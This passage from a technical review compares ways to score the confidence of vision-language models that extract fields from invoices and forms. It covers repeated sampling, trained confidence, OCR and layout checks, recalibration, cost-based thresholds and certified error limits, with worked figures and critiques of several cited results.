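P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is correct, normally requires processing the whole page again. Ma and colleagues reduced the extra processing by 88% by adding the question to the end of the original response, and calibration stayed about the same. But P(True) is not stable when the inputs change. In *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026), it was the best at ranking answers in both English and Chinese when results from all models were pooled. However, its AUROC was lower in Chinese than in English for four of the five individual models, including some whose accuracy barely changed. The pooled figures did not show this decline, so a team that plans to process Chinese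 documents would need to test its own model on them.

### Repeated answers

Self-consistency works with any interface that returns text and lets answers vary. The pipeline sends the same page several times and counts how many answers agree. The temperature setting controls how much the answers vary; at 0, the model chooses the most likely token each time. Jin and colleagues used one answer at temperature 0 and four at 0.7. Kumar used five answers at temperatures chosen at random between 0 and 1. These choices affect the score because a lower temperature produces more agreement whether or not the answers are right. Some services also restrict the temperature. The Bengali study ran Claude Opus 5.5 at its default temperature because the service did not accept 0.

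Cost is the obvious drawback. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared several signals on the same four text classification datasets, with cost measured relative to asking for the label alone:

| Signal | Relative cost | Needs token probabilities | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 1.0 | yes | 0.623 |
| Stated confidence | 1.7 | no | 0.661 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over digit probabilities | 1.7 | yes | 0.670 |
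| Two guesses with stated confidence; higher one used | 2.3 | no | 0.689 |
| Agreement among four answers | 4.0 | no | 0.573 |
| Mean stated confidence over four answers | 6.8 | no | 0.678 |

Stated confidence looks expensive here only because the label is so short. When a request includes a page image and a long list of fields, a few extra digits per field should add proportionally much less. Repeating the request multiplies its full cost, including the image.

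The scores are also coarse. With five answers, the number that match a value can only range from 0 to 5, which gives six possible scores, or five if the pipeline always picks the most common answer, since at least one answer must match it. Ten answers give eleven levels for twice the price. The main difficulty is at the top of the scale, where a threshold cannot separate fields that share the highest score. Suppose all five answers agree on 8,000 of 10,000 fields, and 400 of those 8,000 are wrong. Even the strictest threshold then has an error rate of 5%. To meet a limit of 1%, the pipeline would have to reject everything or find another way to rank the 8,000.

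Ties like these can also make a score look better than it is. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of cases rejected. By convention, such curves end at 100% accuracy when every case is rejected. If many cases share the top score, a straight line from the last real threshold to that end point adds area for accuracy that no threshold can reach. Agreement among four answers ranked first of five methods when the points were joined by straight lines (0.808), but last when they were joined by steps (0.683), which assume no improvement between thresholds. The area for the score based on label probabilities was 0.723 either way. Researchers who include repeated answers in a comparison should therefore specify how they handled ties.

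The main problem is that a model can make the same mistake every time, which more samples would not solve. Suppose it mistakes the delivery date for the invoice date on a particular form with probability 0.98. Five answers will all agree on the wrong date about 90% of the time. If the probability were 0.6, they would all agree on it only 8% of the time, and the disagreement would usually send the field to a reviewer. Repeated sampling can therefore detect errors that vary between answers, but not stable ones. Jin and colleagues conclude that many extraction errors are stable. A new layout could easily produce more of them, for instance if a supplier puts the delivery date where other invoices have the invoice date.

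If a model answers directly at a temperature of 1, the probability that it writes a particular string is the product of the token probabilities. The share of repeated answers that match is then a rough estimate of a probability that can be calculated exactly from a single answer. With five answers and a true probability of 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.18. Repetition can still add information when the model reasons differently each time, or when it writes the same amount in several formats that a matching rule can combine. It may also be the only option when the interface does not return token probabilities.

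### Results on invoices and forms

Jin and colleagues tested stated confidence and self-consistency with two models on three datasets, and Kumar tested both along with the mean log-probability. Their AUROCs were:

| Study and dataset | Model | Stated confidence | Self-consistency | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, DocILE invoices | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.736 | 0.728 | – |
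| | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.702 | 0.660 | – |
| Jin and colleagues, FATURA synthetic invoices | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.614 | 0.605 | – |
| | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.597 | 0.544 | – |
| Jin and colleagues, VRDU advertising forms | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.597 | 0.629 | – |
| | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.550 | 0.560 | – |
| Kumar, DocILE invoices | GPT-4o | 0.692 | 0.744 | 0.705 |

All of these signals rank outputs better than chance, but far from reliably. Self-consistency beat stated confidence in Kumar's test and lost to it in four of the six comparisons by Jin and colleagues. Those six comparisons probably favor stated confidence a little because, according to their appendix, it was averaged over the five answers, which takes as much compute as self-consistency. Kumar's test had 267 fields, about 71 of them wrong, so each AUROC in that row has a standard error of roughly 0.03 and the order of the three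 signals is uncertain.

The AURC values from Kumar's test are also close together, at 0.145 for mean log-probability, 0.146 for stated confidence and 0.138 for self-consistency. At the same overall accuracy, a perfect ranking would give about 0.04 and a random one about 0.27. Calibration differed more, with an ECE of 0.075 for self-consistency, 0.163 for stated confidence and 0.245 for mean log-probability. But repeated answers do not seem to be well calibrated on every task, since they had the highest ECE of any signal, at 0.296, in the classification tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues.

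With an error limit of 10%, Jin and colleagues could accept only 0.1% to 7.0% of fields when they used stated confidence or self-consistency for routing. One reason is that only 52% to 64% of the extracted values were correct under their matching rules, so even a group of fields with well above average accuracy could exceed the limit. A more accurate extractor would allow more fields to be accepted, even if the signals ranked them just as poorly.

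Kumar's result may also understate how much information token probabilities carry. The mean is a poor summary when one bad token makes a value wrong, and Kumar did not report the minimum on its own. A classifier trained on the mean, minimum, spread and entropy of token probabilities from two differently worded requests reached an AUROC of 0.880 on the same fields. Some of that gain must come from the training and the second request. But this result and the Bengali results together suggest that a team with access to token probabilities should not rule them out after testing only the mean.

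### Training a model to state its confidence

Since ordinary training does not teach models to state accurate confidence, several groups have tried to teach it directly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model answer a question and then look at the probability it gives to each possible score from 0 to 100. They adjust the model to reduce

loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²,

where qᵢ is the probability of the score i, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model puts 70% of its probability on "90" and 30% on "50". The loss is 0.08 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Over many questions, the model minimises the loss by putting all its probability on the score closest to its real chance of being right. The method needs only to know which answers were correct. The training used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of general knowledge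 questions that require several steps, and took four minutes on four graphics cards.

On new HotpotQA questions, the ECE of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.480 to 0.041. The improvement was smaller on four other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, common misconceptions and multi-step reasoning. Averaged over those four sets, the results were:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
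|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.226 | 0.125 | 0.568 | 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.315 | 0.254 | 0.598 | 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.380 | 0.210 | 0.522 | 0.654 |

So training improved the ranking of the confidence scores as well as their scale, whereas recalibration with an increasing function cannot improve the ranking. The averages include some failures, though. On the multi-step reasoning questions, Ministral's AUROC was 0.513 before training and 0.515 afterwards.

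The method can also help with a commercial model that outsiders can't retrain. Li and colleagues trained the Llama model to score GPT-4o's answers. Its scores had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

For models that take images, a wrong answer may come from misreading the picture or from faulty reasoning about it. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains a model to state a separate confidence for each and combines the two with the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower one. A visual confidence of 0.95 and a reasoning confidence of 0.30 give 0.46. The training data has no labels for whether the model saw each picture correctly, so the method estimates this by hiding 80% of the image. If the model's description hardly changes, it was probably not relying on the picture. The method also treats a description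 as more certain when its token probabilities are concentrated on a few options.

This training reduced the average ECE of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its average AUROC from 0.524 to 0.763 on 13 sets of visual questions, mostly mathematics and logic. Accuracy rose from 52% to 73%, so the training also changed the answers. RLCR, an earlier method that rewards correct answers and subtracts the squared error of a single stated score, achieved an ECE of 0.167 and an AUROC of 0.694 on the same questions.

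In one experiment, Xiao and colleagues removed the pictures from questions that could not be answered without them. The original model's average stated confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.70, while the trained model's fell from 0.83 to 0.22. Document extraction poses a similar problem when a value on a form is missing or unreadable. If a model's confidence dropped as sharply there, its outputs would be much easier to route, but a smudged digit is a much less obvious problem than a missing picture.

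These methods train a model to state its probability of being right, not to meet an error limit or accept as many cases as possible. In the closest test to routing, Li and colleagues sent the 100 to 400 least confident answers to GPT-4o for correction. With the same number of corrections, accuracy on HotpotQA was up to 9.3% higher using the trained confidence scores than using the untrained ones.

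Neither ConfTuner nor VL-Calibration was tested on extracting fields from documents. Both papers test a kind of drift by including datasets that differ from the training data, but those datasets change the questions rather than introduce a new supplier's layout, a worse scanner or unfamiliar handwriting. For the Llama model, ConfTuner's calibration error was about three times as high on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, so a model trained on one team's invoices will probably give less accurate confidence scores on another's.

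## Legibility, page position and a second reading as signals

A model's own scores come from the same reading of the page as its answer, so a misread digit can score as high as a correct one. A pipeline can sometimes tell the two apart by checking how sharp the print is, whether separate software reads the same characters, where the value sits on the page, whether the amounts add up, and whether a second model returns the same answer. Kumar and Jin et al. each built a system that combines several of these checks, and both systems rank fields much better than stated confidence does.

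### Fluent readings of illegible text

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested 17 text-reading systems on 175 pages, mostly typewritten, from microfilmed archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship. Where they could write their own prompt, they told the model to mark unreadable text as illegible. In one region with no readable text, most of the vision-language models they show still wrote plausible words, which differed between models. The words presumably came from what the models had learned about language, so their token probabilities can be high.

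Poor legibility explains only some of the errors. The models also replaced people's names and countries with others, and in most of these cases the print was perfectly clear, so a sharpness check would miss the error.

Some of the missing information exists inside the model. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, trained small classifiers on the internal states of vision-language models to decide when to withhold answers to questions about text in images. The classifiers' decisions were 7.6% more accurate than those of the best alternative. MacDonald, Khosravi and colleagues, in *Embedding Confidence to Enhance Trust in AI Document Entity Extraction*, asked a small model whether a job title was correct for a résumé. The model rejected only 13% of the wrong titles, but a classifier trained on its internal states rejected 99%. The wrong titles were artificial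 and probably easier to spot than real extraction errors. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely provide.

### Agreement with separate text recognition

Conventional OCR software recognises characters with little influence from a language model. When Lee and colleagues scrambled the inner letters of English words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd", conventional OCR never restored the original word. Qwen3.5-4B restored 27% of the words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a vision-language model specialised for reading text, restored 59%. Gemini-3-Flash restored none, so not every vision-language model does this. But if a model replaces an unusual spelling with a common one, comparing its output with that of conventional OCR has a good chance of revealing the change.

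The simplest check is whether the extracted value appears anywhere in the OCR text. This catches invented values but not real ones copied from the wrong place, which seem to be far more common. In the FATURA test by Jin and colleagues, 98.4% of Gemini's values were on the page but only 63.9% were correct. So at least 34.5% of all values, or 96% of the errors, were on the page but wrong. The same calculation gives at least 70% of the errors for every model and dataset they tested.

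OCR errors also cause false alarms. On the Uruguayan pages, the OCR program docTR had a median word error rate of 25%, compared with 5% for the best vision-language model. A pipeline that required the OCR and model readings to match on these pages would send many correct values to reviewers.

Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, measured this drawback on receipts. They fine-tuned a small language model and accepted a receipt only if every extracted value appeared word for word in the OCR text. On CORD, all receipts passed. On SROIE, 61.1% passed, and the share that were entirely correct rose only from 16.9% of all receipts to 19.7% of those that passed. The check therefore rejected about 29% of the entirely correct receipts. The model also took its text from the same OCR program, so a match showed only that it had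 copied the text correctly. The comparison is independent only if the model reads the image itself.

### Sharpness and position

Jin and colleagues measure sharpness with the variance of the Laplacian, as does Kumar. The software calculates how much each pixel's brightness differs from its neighbours', then how much those differences vary across the area. Crisp edges produce much more variation than blurred ones. Both systems measure sharpness around the value instead of over the whole page, because a stamp or fold may spoil only one field. However, they use OCR to locate the value, so if OCR cannot read it, the measurement may be unavailable or taken in the wrong place.

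Page position can reveal an error even when the text is sharp. The print date that Gemini mistook for an issue date was in the footer, where issue dates rarely appear, so the combined system from Jin and colleagues gave it a score of only 0.083.

Position on the page is a poor measure by itself, since a scan may be shifted or enlarged. Jin and colleagues use

offset = (centre of value − centre of label) / height of label,

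calculated separately for the horizontal and vertical directions. If the centre of an amount is 180 pixels to the right of the centre of the word "Total", and that word is 20 pixels high, the horizontal offset is 9. At twice the resolution it is still 9. The software takes the nearest suitable text to the left on the same line as the label, or failing that the text above. It does not check what the label says, which lets it handle unfamiliar wording but also means it may choose the wrong text.

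### Sums and checksums

On an invoice, net plus tax should equal the gross total, and the line items should add up to the net amount. Hemmer and colleagues tested relationships like these on the same receipts, along with the OCR match:

| Dataset | Entirely right, all receipts | Passed both checks | Entirely right among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORD | 74.0% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| SROIE | 16.9% | 46.4% | 25.3% |

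A receipt can pass every check and still contain errors. Checking sums doesn't detect errors in names. The software also skips an equation if it lacks one of the amounts, and it calculates some missing amounts from the others, so they agree automatically. A model that extracts fewer fields therefore has fewer chances to fail. The tolerance for rounding was 0.5%, so an error of 50 on a total of 10,000 would pass.

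Correct readings can also break the rules. Among the hand-labelled receipts, 3.5% in CORD and 4.5% in SROIE broke at least one. The most common reason was confusion between decimal points and commas, but a few receipts contained wrong sums.

Some identifiers include check digits. An IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, must leave a remainder of 1 when software converts it to a number and divides by 97. This check catches any single misread digit, and a random wrong number passes only about 1% of the time. But if the model puts the customer's account number where the supplier's should be, the check still passes because the number is valid. Jin and colleagues found that such rules added little in their tests, because the public datasets had no identifiers with check digits and most wrong values were well formed.

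### Agreement with a second model

If two models make errors independently, they will rarely both be wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models would be wrong on 0.5% of fields if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 2.5%, so half of the better model's errors would fall on fields that the other model also gets wrong. For extraction this is an upper limit on the errors that agreement hides, since two wrong models may return different values.

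Choosing models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues studied true-or-false claims, using classifiers on the models' internal states. Pairing different model families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They also trained a detector for these shared errors, which had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

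Better models may not solve this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. When two related Llama models both missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

Models can also make the same mistake because they are given the same instructions. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) changed one rule about which attachments to count in data on debt covenants in company filings. The share of filings that each system marked as positive rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two systems changed by at most 0.30 points. If a prompt defines "total" wrongly, two models may agree on the wrong amount for every invoice. Unclear instructions can instead cause disagreement. In *Unlocking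 Criminal Court Decisions* (2026), models disagreed on categories that also divided human annotators, so some disagreements called for a clearer rule rather than a correction.

The usefulness of a second model also depends on whether it grades the existing transcription or makes its own for comparison. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 1,000 PDF pages whose transcriptions people had scored for quality. Comparing transcriptions was better at identifying the right quality band overall, with an F1 of 48 to 51 against 36 to 40 for grading. But for pages in the best band, grading did better with two of the three models tested, including GPT-4o (72 against 57). Those are the pages a pipeline would want to accept, so the overall F1 overstates the advantage of comparison for routing.

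A second reading can come from the same model with a different prompt, as Kumar did. Combining a review by the same model with one by a different model may work better. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), this combination covered 56.7% of known errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model.

### Combining perception, layout and validation

The system from Jin and colleagues calculates 34 features for each extracted value and combines them into one score. It works as follows:

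1. A vision-language model reads the image and returns the values. OCR separately produces the words on the page and their positions.
2. The software looks for each value among the OCR words. If it finds none, the value may be invented or misread. If it finds several, it is unclear which one the model used.
3. Eleven perception features describe the sharpness, contrast and size of the print, the difference between the model's text and the OCR text, the model's stated confidence, and the value itself, such as how many easily confused characters it has.
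4. The software divides the page into a 32 × 32 grid and marks the cells that contain text. It then retrieves the 50 past pages with the most similar pattern. Two invoices from one supplier will usually match, whatever their amounts and dates.
5. Fifteen layout features describe the value's position and how familiar the page is. To score the position, the software starts with where the field usually appears in all past documents, then adjusts this towards its position on the retrieved pages, giving the most similar pages more weight.
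6. Eight validation features cover formats, plausible ranges, checksums, sums and whether a second model returned the same value.
7. LightGBM, a program that builds a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, turns the features into a probability that the value is correct. It learns from past values that people have marked as right or wrong.

If the two models disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher score. The results on documents of familiar types were:

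| | DocILE | FATURA | VRDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values, Qwen / Gemini | 51.7% / 53.8% | 60.2% / 63.9% | 63.3% / 63.7% |
| AUROC, Qwen / Gemini | 0.911 / 0.908 | 0.990 / 0.996 | 0.921 / 0.934 |
| AUROC, both models | 0.915 | 0.997 | 0.928 |
| Coverage at 5% error, both models | 28.1% | 68.4% | 41.3% |
| Coverage at 10% error, both models | 49.4% | 72.3% | 70.8% |
| Coverage at 20% error, both models | 66.5% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

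At the 10% limit, the models' own scores had allowed coverage of only 0.1% to 7.0%. The new system improves on this by a large margin, although the comparison favors it because it was trained on labelled errors and the models' own scores were not.

The coverage figures are probably observed results rather than certified ones. The system sets its threshold with Learn-then-Test, which can guarantee an error limit with a chosen probability. But Jin and colleagues do not state that probability, and they describe the figures as holding the "empirical error" within the limit. One of the smallest figures, 0.1% of the FATURA fields, is also only about two accepted cases, while certifying a 10% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 29, even if all are correct.

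The low accuracy of the extracted values limits coverage. At a 10% error limit, coverage cannot exceed overall accuracy divided by 0.9, which is 66.9% for Qwen on FATURA and 71.0% for Gemini. The system reached 66.3% and 70.5%, so a better confidence score could hardly have raised coverage. Using both models raised it to 72.3%, above either model's limit, which is possible because choosing the better of two values raises accuracy. On DocILE, the system reached only 39.3% with Qwen, against a limit of 57.4%.

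Models get over a third of the values wrong even on clean synthetic invoices, which is surprising. Some of these errors probably come from mismatches between the prompt's field definitions and the dataset's labels, which Jin and colleagues had to map from 24 classes to 14. Such errors would recur on every page that uses the same template, so a classifier could easily learn to reject them. With a more accurate extractor, a larger share of the errors would be rare, isolated misreadings, so the AUROC of 0.997 may not hold for that extractor.

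The contribution of each group of features is also uncertain. Layout accounted for 49% of the influence on the scores, perception for 39% and validation for the rest. These percentages describe how much the trained classifier used each group, not how much worse it would do without that group, and the paper does not report results with a group removed.

A 10% error rate is also high for a bank. On DocILE, the system would accept about 2,500 of roughly 5,100 fields, and up to 250 of those could be wrong. Halving the error limit to 5% would still allow one in twenty accepted fields to be wrong, and would lower coverage to 28.1%.

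### Reading the same page in two ways

Kumar's system has GPT-4o read each document twice. One prompt asks for specific fields, which pushes the model to supply a value even when the page has none. The other asks it to list the values it finds for those fields anywhere on the page, which makes it more likely to miss an inconspicuous value than to invent one. If only the field-by-field reading returns a purchase order number, the page may not contain one.

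Each reading also returns the text near the value. The software finds this text in the output of Amazon's OCR service Textract and measures how far apart the two locations are. Both readings might return 1,250.00, for example, but one may have taken it from the subtotal and the other from the total. CatBoost, another program based on decision trees, combines 40 features covering token probabilities, OCR, agreement, location, sharpness and field type. Kumar trained it on 1,072 invoice fields from DocILE and tested it on 267, with these results:

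| Evidence used, in addition to field type | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Location and sharpness | 0.814 | 0.103 |
| Agreement between the two readings | 0.828 | 0.102 |
| Token probabilities | 0.880 | 0.076 |
| OCR | 0.896 | 0.079 |
| Everything except the whole-page reading | 0.911 | 0.065 |
| Everything | 0.928 | 0.043 |

Kumar concludes that OCR evidence is more useful than token probabilities and that the whole-page reading adds the most in the final step. The test is too small to establish either conclusion. Only 71 of the 267 fields were wrong, so each of the higher AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.02, while the differences behind the two conclusions are 0.016 and 0.017. The table supports the broader conclusion that combining several kinds of evidence works better than stated confidence or repeated answers, though some of that gain comes from training.

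The AURC of 0.043 is too low to be consistent with the other results. The 196 correct and 71 wrong fields form 13,916 pairs of one correct and one wrong field, and an AUROC of 0.928 means that about 1,000 of these pairs are in the wrong order. For that number of misordered pairs, AURC is lowest when all the wrong fields are ranked consecutively, with 14 correct fields below them, and even then it is about 0.056. Kumar may have calculated AURC in an unusual way or on different fields, but the figure cannot support the claim that the whole-page reading cut AURC by a third.

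Kumar's main claim for automation cannot be true as stated. The paper reports the 99.1% accuracy both for the highest score band and at 80% coverage, but accuracy at 80% coverage cannot exceed 91.6%. At that coverage, about 214 of the test fields are accepted. Only 196 fields in the whole test were correct, so at least 18 of the accepted fields must be wrong, whereas 99.1% accuracy would allow only two errors.

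The figure for the highest band is possible. If it comes from these 267 fields, there must have been one error among 106 to 117 fields, because two errors would require more correct fields than there were. Coverage would then be 40% to 44%, about half of what the paper claims. With a single error in a sample that small, the true error rate could easily be 3% or 4%.

### What the extra evidence costs

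Kumar's system needs two model calls and OCR for every document. The full version of Jin and colleagues' system needs two models, OCR and an index of past pages. They say one call per model is enough in practice, but they took the values and stated confidence in their tests from five calls, so using one call might change performance somewhat. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a way to reduce the second model's computation. The second model processes the first model's answer once instead of writing its own, and its token probabilities provide the score. This needs no labelled examples, but it may penalise a correct answer for its wording.

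Both combined systems need labelled examples, particularly of errors. Kumar's training set contained about 285 wrong fields. If an extractor were right 98% of the time, a team would need to label about 14,000 randomly chosen fields to find that many.

Dependence on OCR may be the hardest drawback to control. The combined systems use OCR to find values, measure print quality and compare locations, so a single OCR failure can affect many features. A new version of the OCR software could also change the scores even if the documents and the extraction model stay the same. A team would then need to retest the threshold, as it would after replacing the model.

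## Setting the threshold from costs, an error limit or reviewer time

A team can set the confidence threshold from the costs of errors and reviews, a limit on the error rate among accepted cases, or the number of cases reviewers can handle. Only the cost calculation needs calibrated scores.

### Recalibrating the scores

Temperature scaling adjusts every score with a single number, T. A model that chooses among options gives each option a raw number z and converts these into probabilities with

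pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σ exp(zₖ / T).

Before recalibration, T is 1. Raising T pulls the probabilities closer together, and lowering it spreads them apart. For a field with a single score, the equivalent is to raise the odds to the power 1/T. For example, a score of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1. With T = 2, the odds become √19, or about 4.36 to 1, and the score falls to 0.81.

Temperature scaling sets T to the value that makes the correct answers in a calibration set most probable. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, applied this to Laya, an open model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. On short requests to a voice assistant, one version of Laya was underconfident in English, and T = 0.40 cut its ECE from 0.232 to 0.022. Another version was overconfident in Portuguese, and T = 1.77 cut its ECE from 0.110 to 0.045. The method did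 not work for Jev, a commercial model that rounds its probabilities to two decimals, because about three quarters of its answers had a reported probability of exactly 1.00, which no temperature can change.

Isotonic regression is more flexible because it requires only that a case with a higher old score never gets a lower new one. The method sorts labelled cases by score, replaces each score with the accuracy observed there, and merges neighbouring groups if accuracy falls as the score rises. Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 fields right at a score of 0.7, 70 of 100 at 0.8 and 90 of 100 at 0.9. Accuracy falls between the first two groups, so all 200 fields in those groups get a new score of 0.75, while the top group stays at 0.90.

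In the study of IT tickets described earlier, Gupta applied isotonic regression to the stated confidence of four language models, each with two prompts. ECE fell from 0.33–0.59 to 0.01–0.05, but AUROC never changed by more than 0.007, because recalibration adds no information about individual cases. Isotonic regression creates ties, which can weaken the ranking slightly. Temperature scaling can reorder a few cases when there are three or more options, because the new top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options.

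*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) compared isotonic regression with temperature scaling on a small model that extracted camera settings from search queries. Isotonic regression lowered ECE from 0.12 to 0.03, and temperature scaling lowered it to 0.08. The comparison seems to use the same 22,500 queries for fitting and measuring, which favours isotonic regression because it is more flexible, though probably not by much with that many queries.

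Kotte's pipeline sent low-scoring queries to a larger model instead of to people. At an F1 of 0.91, it cost 2.08 units per query with a threshold on recalibrated scores and 2.18 with one on raw scores. The difference more likely comes from how Kotte set the two thresholds, or from rounding, than from recalibration, which Kotte credits with most of the benefit. Both sets of scores rank queries by the same underlying signal, so at exactly the same accuracy the two thresholds should escalate the same queries, apart from ties.

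### A threshold from costs

Suppose a correct automatic decision costs 0, a human decision costs 1 and a wrong automatic decision costs 5. If an output has probability p of being correct, accepting it costs 5 × (1 − p) on average. Accepting is at least as cheap as asking a person when

5 × (1 − p) ≤ 1, or p ≥ 0.80.

If correct outputs cost nothing, the break-even probability is 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost. This is Chow's rule with the costs filled in, and it assumes reviewers never make mistakes. Lonkar adds a term for the share of reviewed cases that remain wrong, which lowers the break-even probability by that share because review is worth less. If 5% of cases are still wrong after review, a break-even probability of 0.80 drops to 0.75.

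Gupta used the costs 0, 1 and 5 with the simple word-frequency classifier. On 4,784 calibration tickets, a threshold of 0.60 had the lowest cost of the five candidates. On the test tickets, it reduced the average cost per ticket from 0.763 to 0.472 and the share of all tickets sent to the wrong team from 15.3% to 3.5%. Coverage at this threshold was about 70%, and 5% of accepted cases were wrong, as shown earlier.

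The rule says to accept at 0.80, yet 0.60 was cheaper because this classifier was underconfident. Subtracting the results at neighbouring thresholds gives the accuracy in each band of scores:

| Raw score | Share of tickets | Correct | Average cost if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 19.0% | 53% | 2.33 |
| 0.50–0.60 | 10.5% | 73% | 1.36 |
| 0.60–0.70 | 10.4% | 84% | 0.79 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 11.4% | 91% | 0.46 |
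| 0.80–0.90 | 15.0% | 96% | 0.22 |
| 0.90 and above | 33.7% | 99% | 0.03 |

Sending a ticket to a person costs 1, so accepting the model's output is cheaper in every band from 0.60 upwards. Tickets scored between 0.60 and 0.70 were right 84% of the time, which is above the break-even probability of 0.80. Using 0.80 as the threshold on the raw scores would have raised the cost to 0.556. Gupta also tried error costs of 2, 10 and 20. The break-even probabilities are then 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95, but the cheapest raw thresholds on the calibration tickets were again lower, at 0.39, 0.71 and 0.79.

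The language models show the opposite problem. GPT-4o-mini's raw score was always 1.000, which would make the rule accept every ticket, at an average cost of 2.71. With the recalibrated score of 0.480, the rule deferred every ticket, at a cost of 1. It also deferred every ticket for six of the other seven combinations of model and prompt. For the seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples in the prompt, it accepted 19 of 1,000 tickets, all correctly. These results are weak evidence of what a stronger or better-prompted model could do, because the models were small and saw at most 24 examples, while the classifier was trained on 33,486 tickets.

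One can therefore use costs either by recalibrating the scores and applying the formula, or by searching a calibration set for the raw threshold with the lowest cost, as Gupta did with the classifier. Searching needs no recalibration, but it works badly when errors are very costly, because the chosen threshold then depends on a few mistakes. When Brom and Weigang set the cost of an error at 100 reviews, the threshold found by searching for one version of Laya cost 0.90 reviews per case on new data, compared with 0.59 for the formula's threshold of 0.99.

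The formula is also weak at that extreme, because a single temperature may not correct the very highest scores. For another version of Laya, recalibration raised the cost from 0.83 to 1.01, although the increase rests on five accepted errors instead of one. With more moderate error costs, recalibration helped where the scores were badly off. When an error cost as much as 10 reviews, it lowered the overconfident version's cost from 0.99 to 0.79.

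These costs are all hypothetical, and Gupta did not measure them at any organisation. For many documents nobody knows what a wrong value costs, so an error limit may be easier to agree on than a cost.

### Why a threshold that looks good is often too low

Choosing the lowest threshold that meets a 1% error limit among accepted cases in a labelled sample tends to underestimate the true error rate, because the same sample is used both to choose the threshold and to measure its errors. Suppose a threshold accepts 500 cases and its true error rate is 1.5%. About a quarter of the time, those cases will contain five errors or fewer, and the threshold will appear to meet the limit. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance.

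Brom and Weigang drew thousands of calibration samples from the same data to measure how often the chosen threshold lets the error rate exceed the limit. In tests where the limit restricted what the pipeline could accept, this happened with 39% to 53% of samples of 1,000 cases. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) reports that 49% to 73% of trials exceeded the limit in simulations with 200 calibration cases.

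### Certifying an error limit

Learn then Test, the method Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, introduced, requires stronger evidence before it allows a threshold. For a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, it works as follows:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels, from strictest to loosest.
2. At the strictest threshold, count the accepted calibration cases, n, and the wrong ones among them, k.
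3. Calculate the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n cases if the true error rate were exactly 1%.
4. If this probability is at most 5%, certify the threshold and move to the next one. Otherwise stop.
5. Use the loosest certified threshold. If there is none, send every case to a person.

The calculation in step 3 is equivalent to checking a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors is exactly 5%. The threshold passes if this bound is no higher than 1%.

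Testing many thresholds is safe because the procedure stops at the first failure. It can certify a threshold that breaks the limit only if it first certifies the strictest such threshold, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If the thresholds are tested in any other order, a simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of thresholds, but this requires more data.

Brom and Weigang skip very strict thresholds because these accept so few cases that they would fail even without errors, stopping the procedure immediately. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) distinguishes the result in step 5, which means that no useful threshold has been established, from an ordinary deferral. For this method, the paper uses "calibration" to mean choosing a threshold, not correcting the scores. The certification sample should exclude data used to fit or recalibrate the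 scores.

### How many labelled cases this takes

With no errors among n accepted cases, the probability in step 3 is 0.99ⁿ. For this to be at most 0.05,

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1,

so certification takes 299 accepted cases. Each error raises the number:

| Error limit | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

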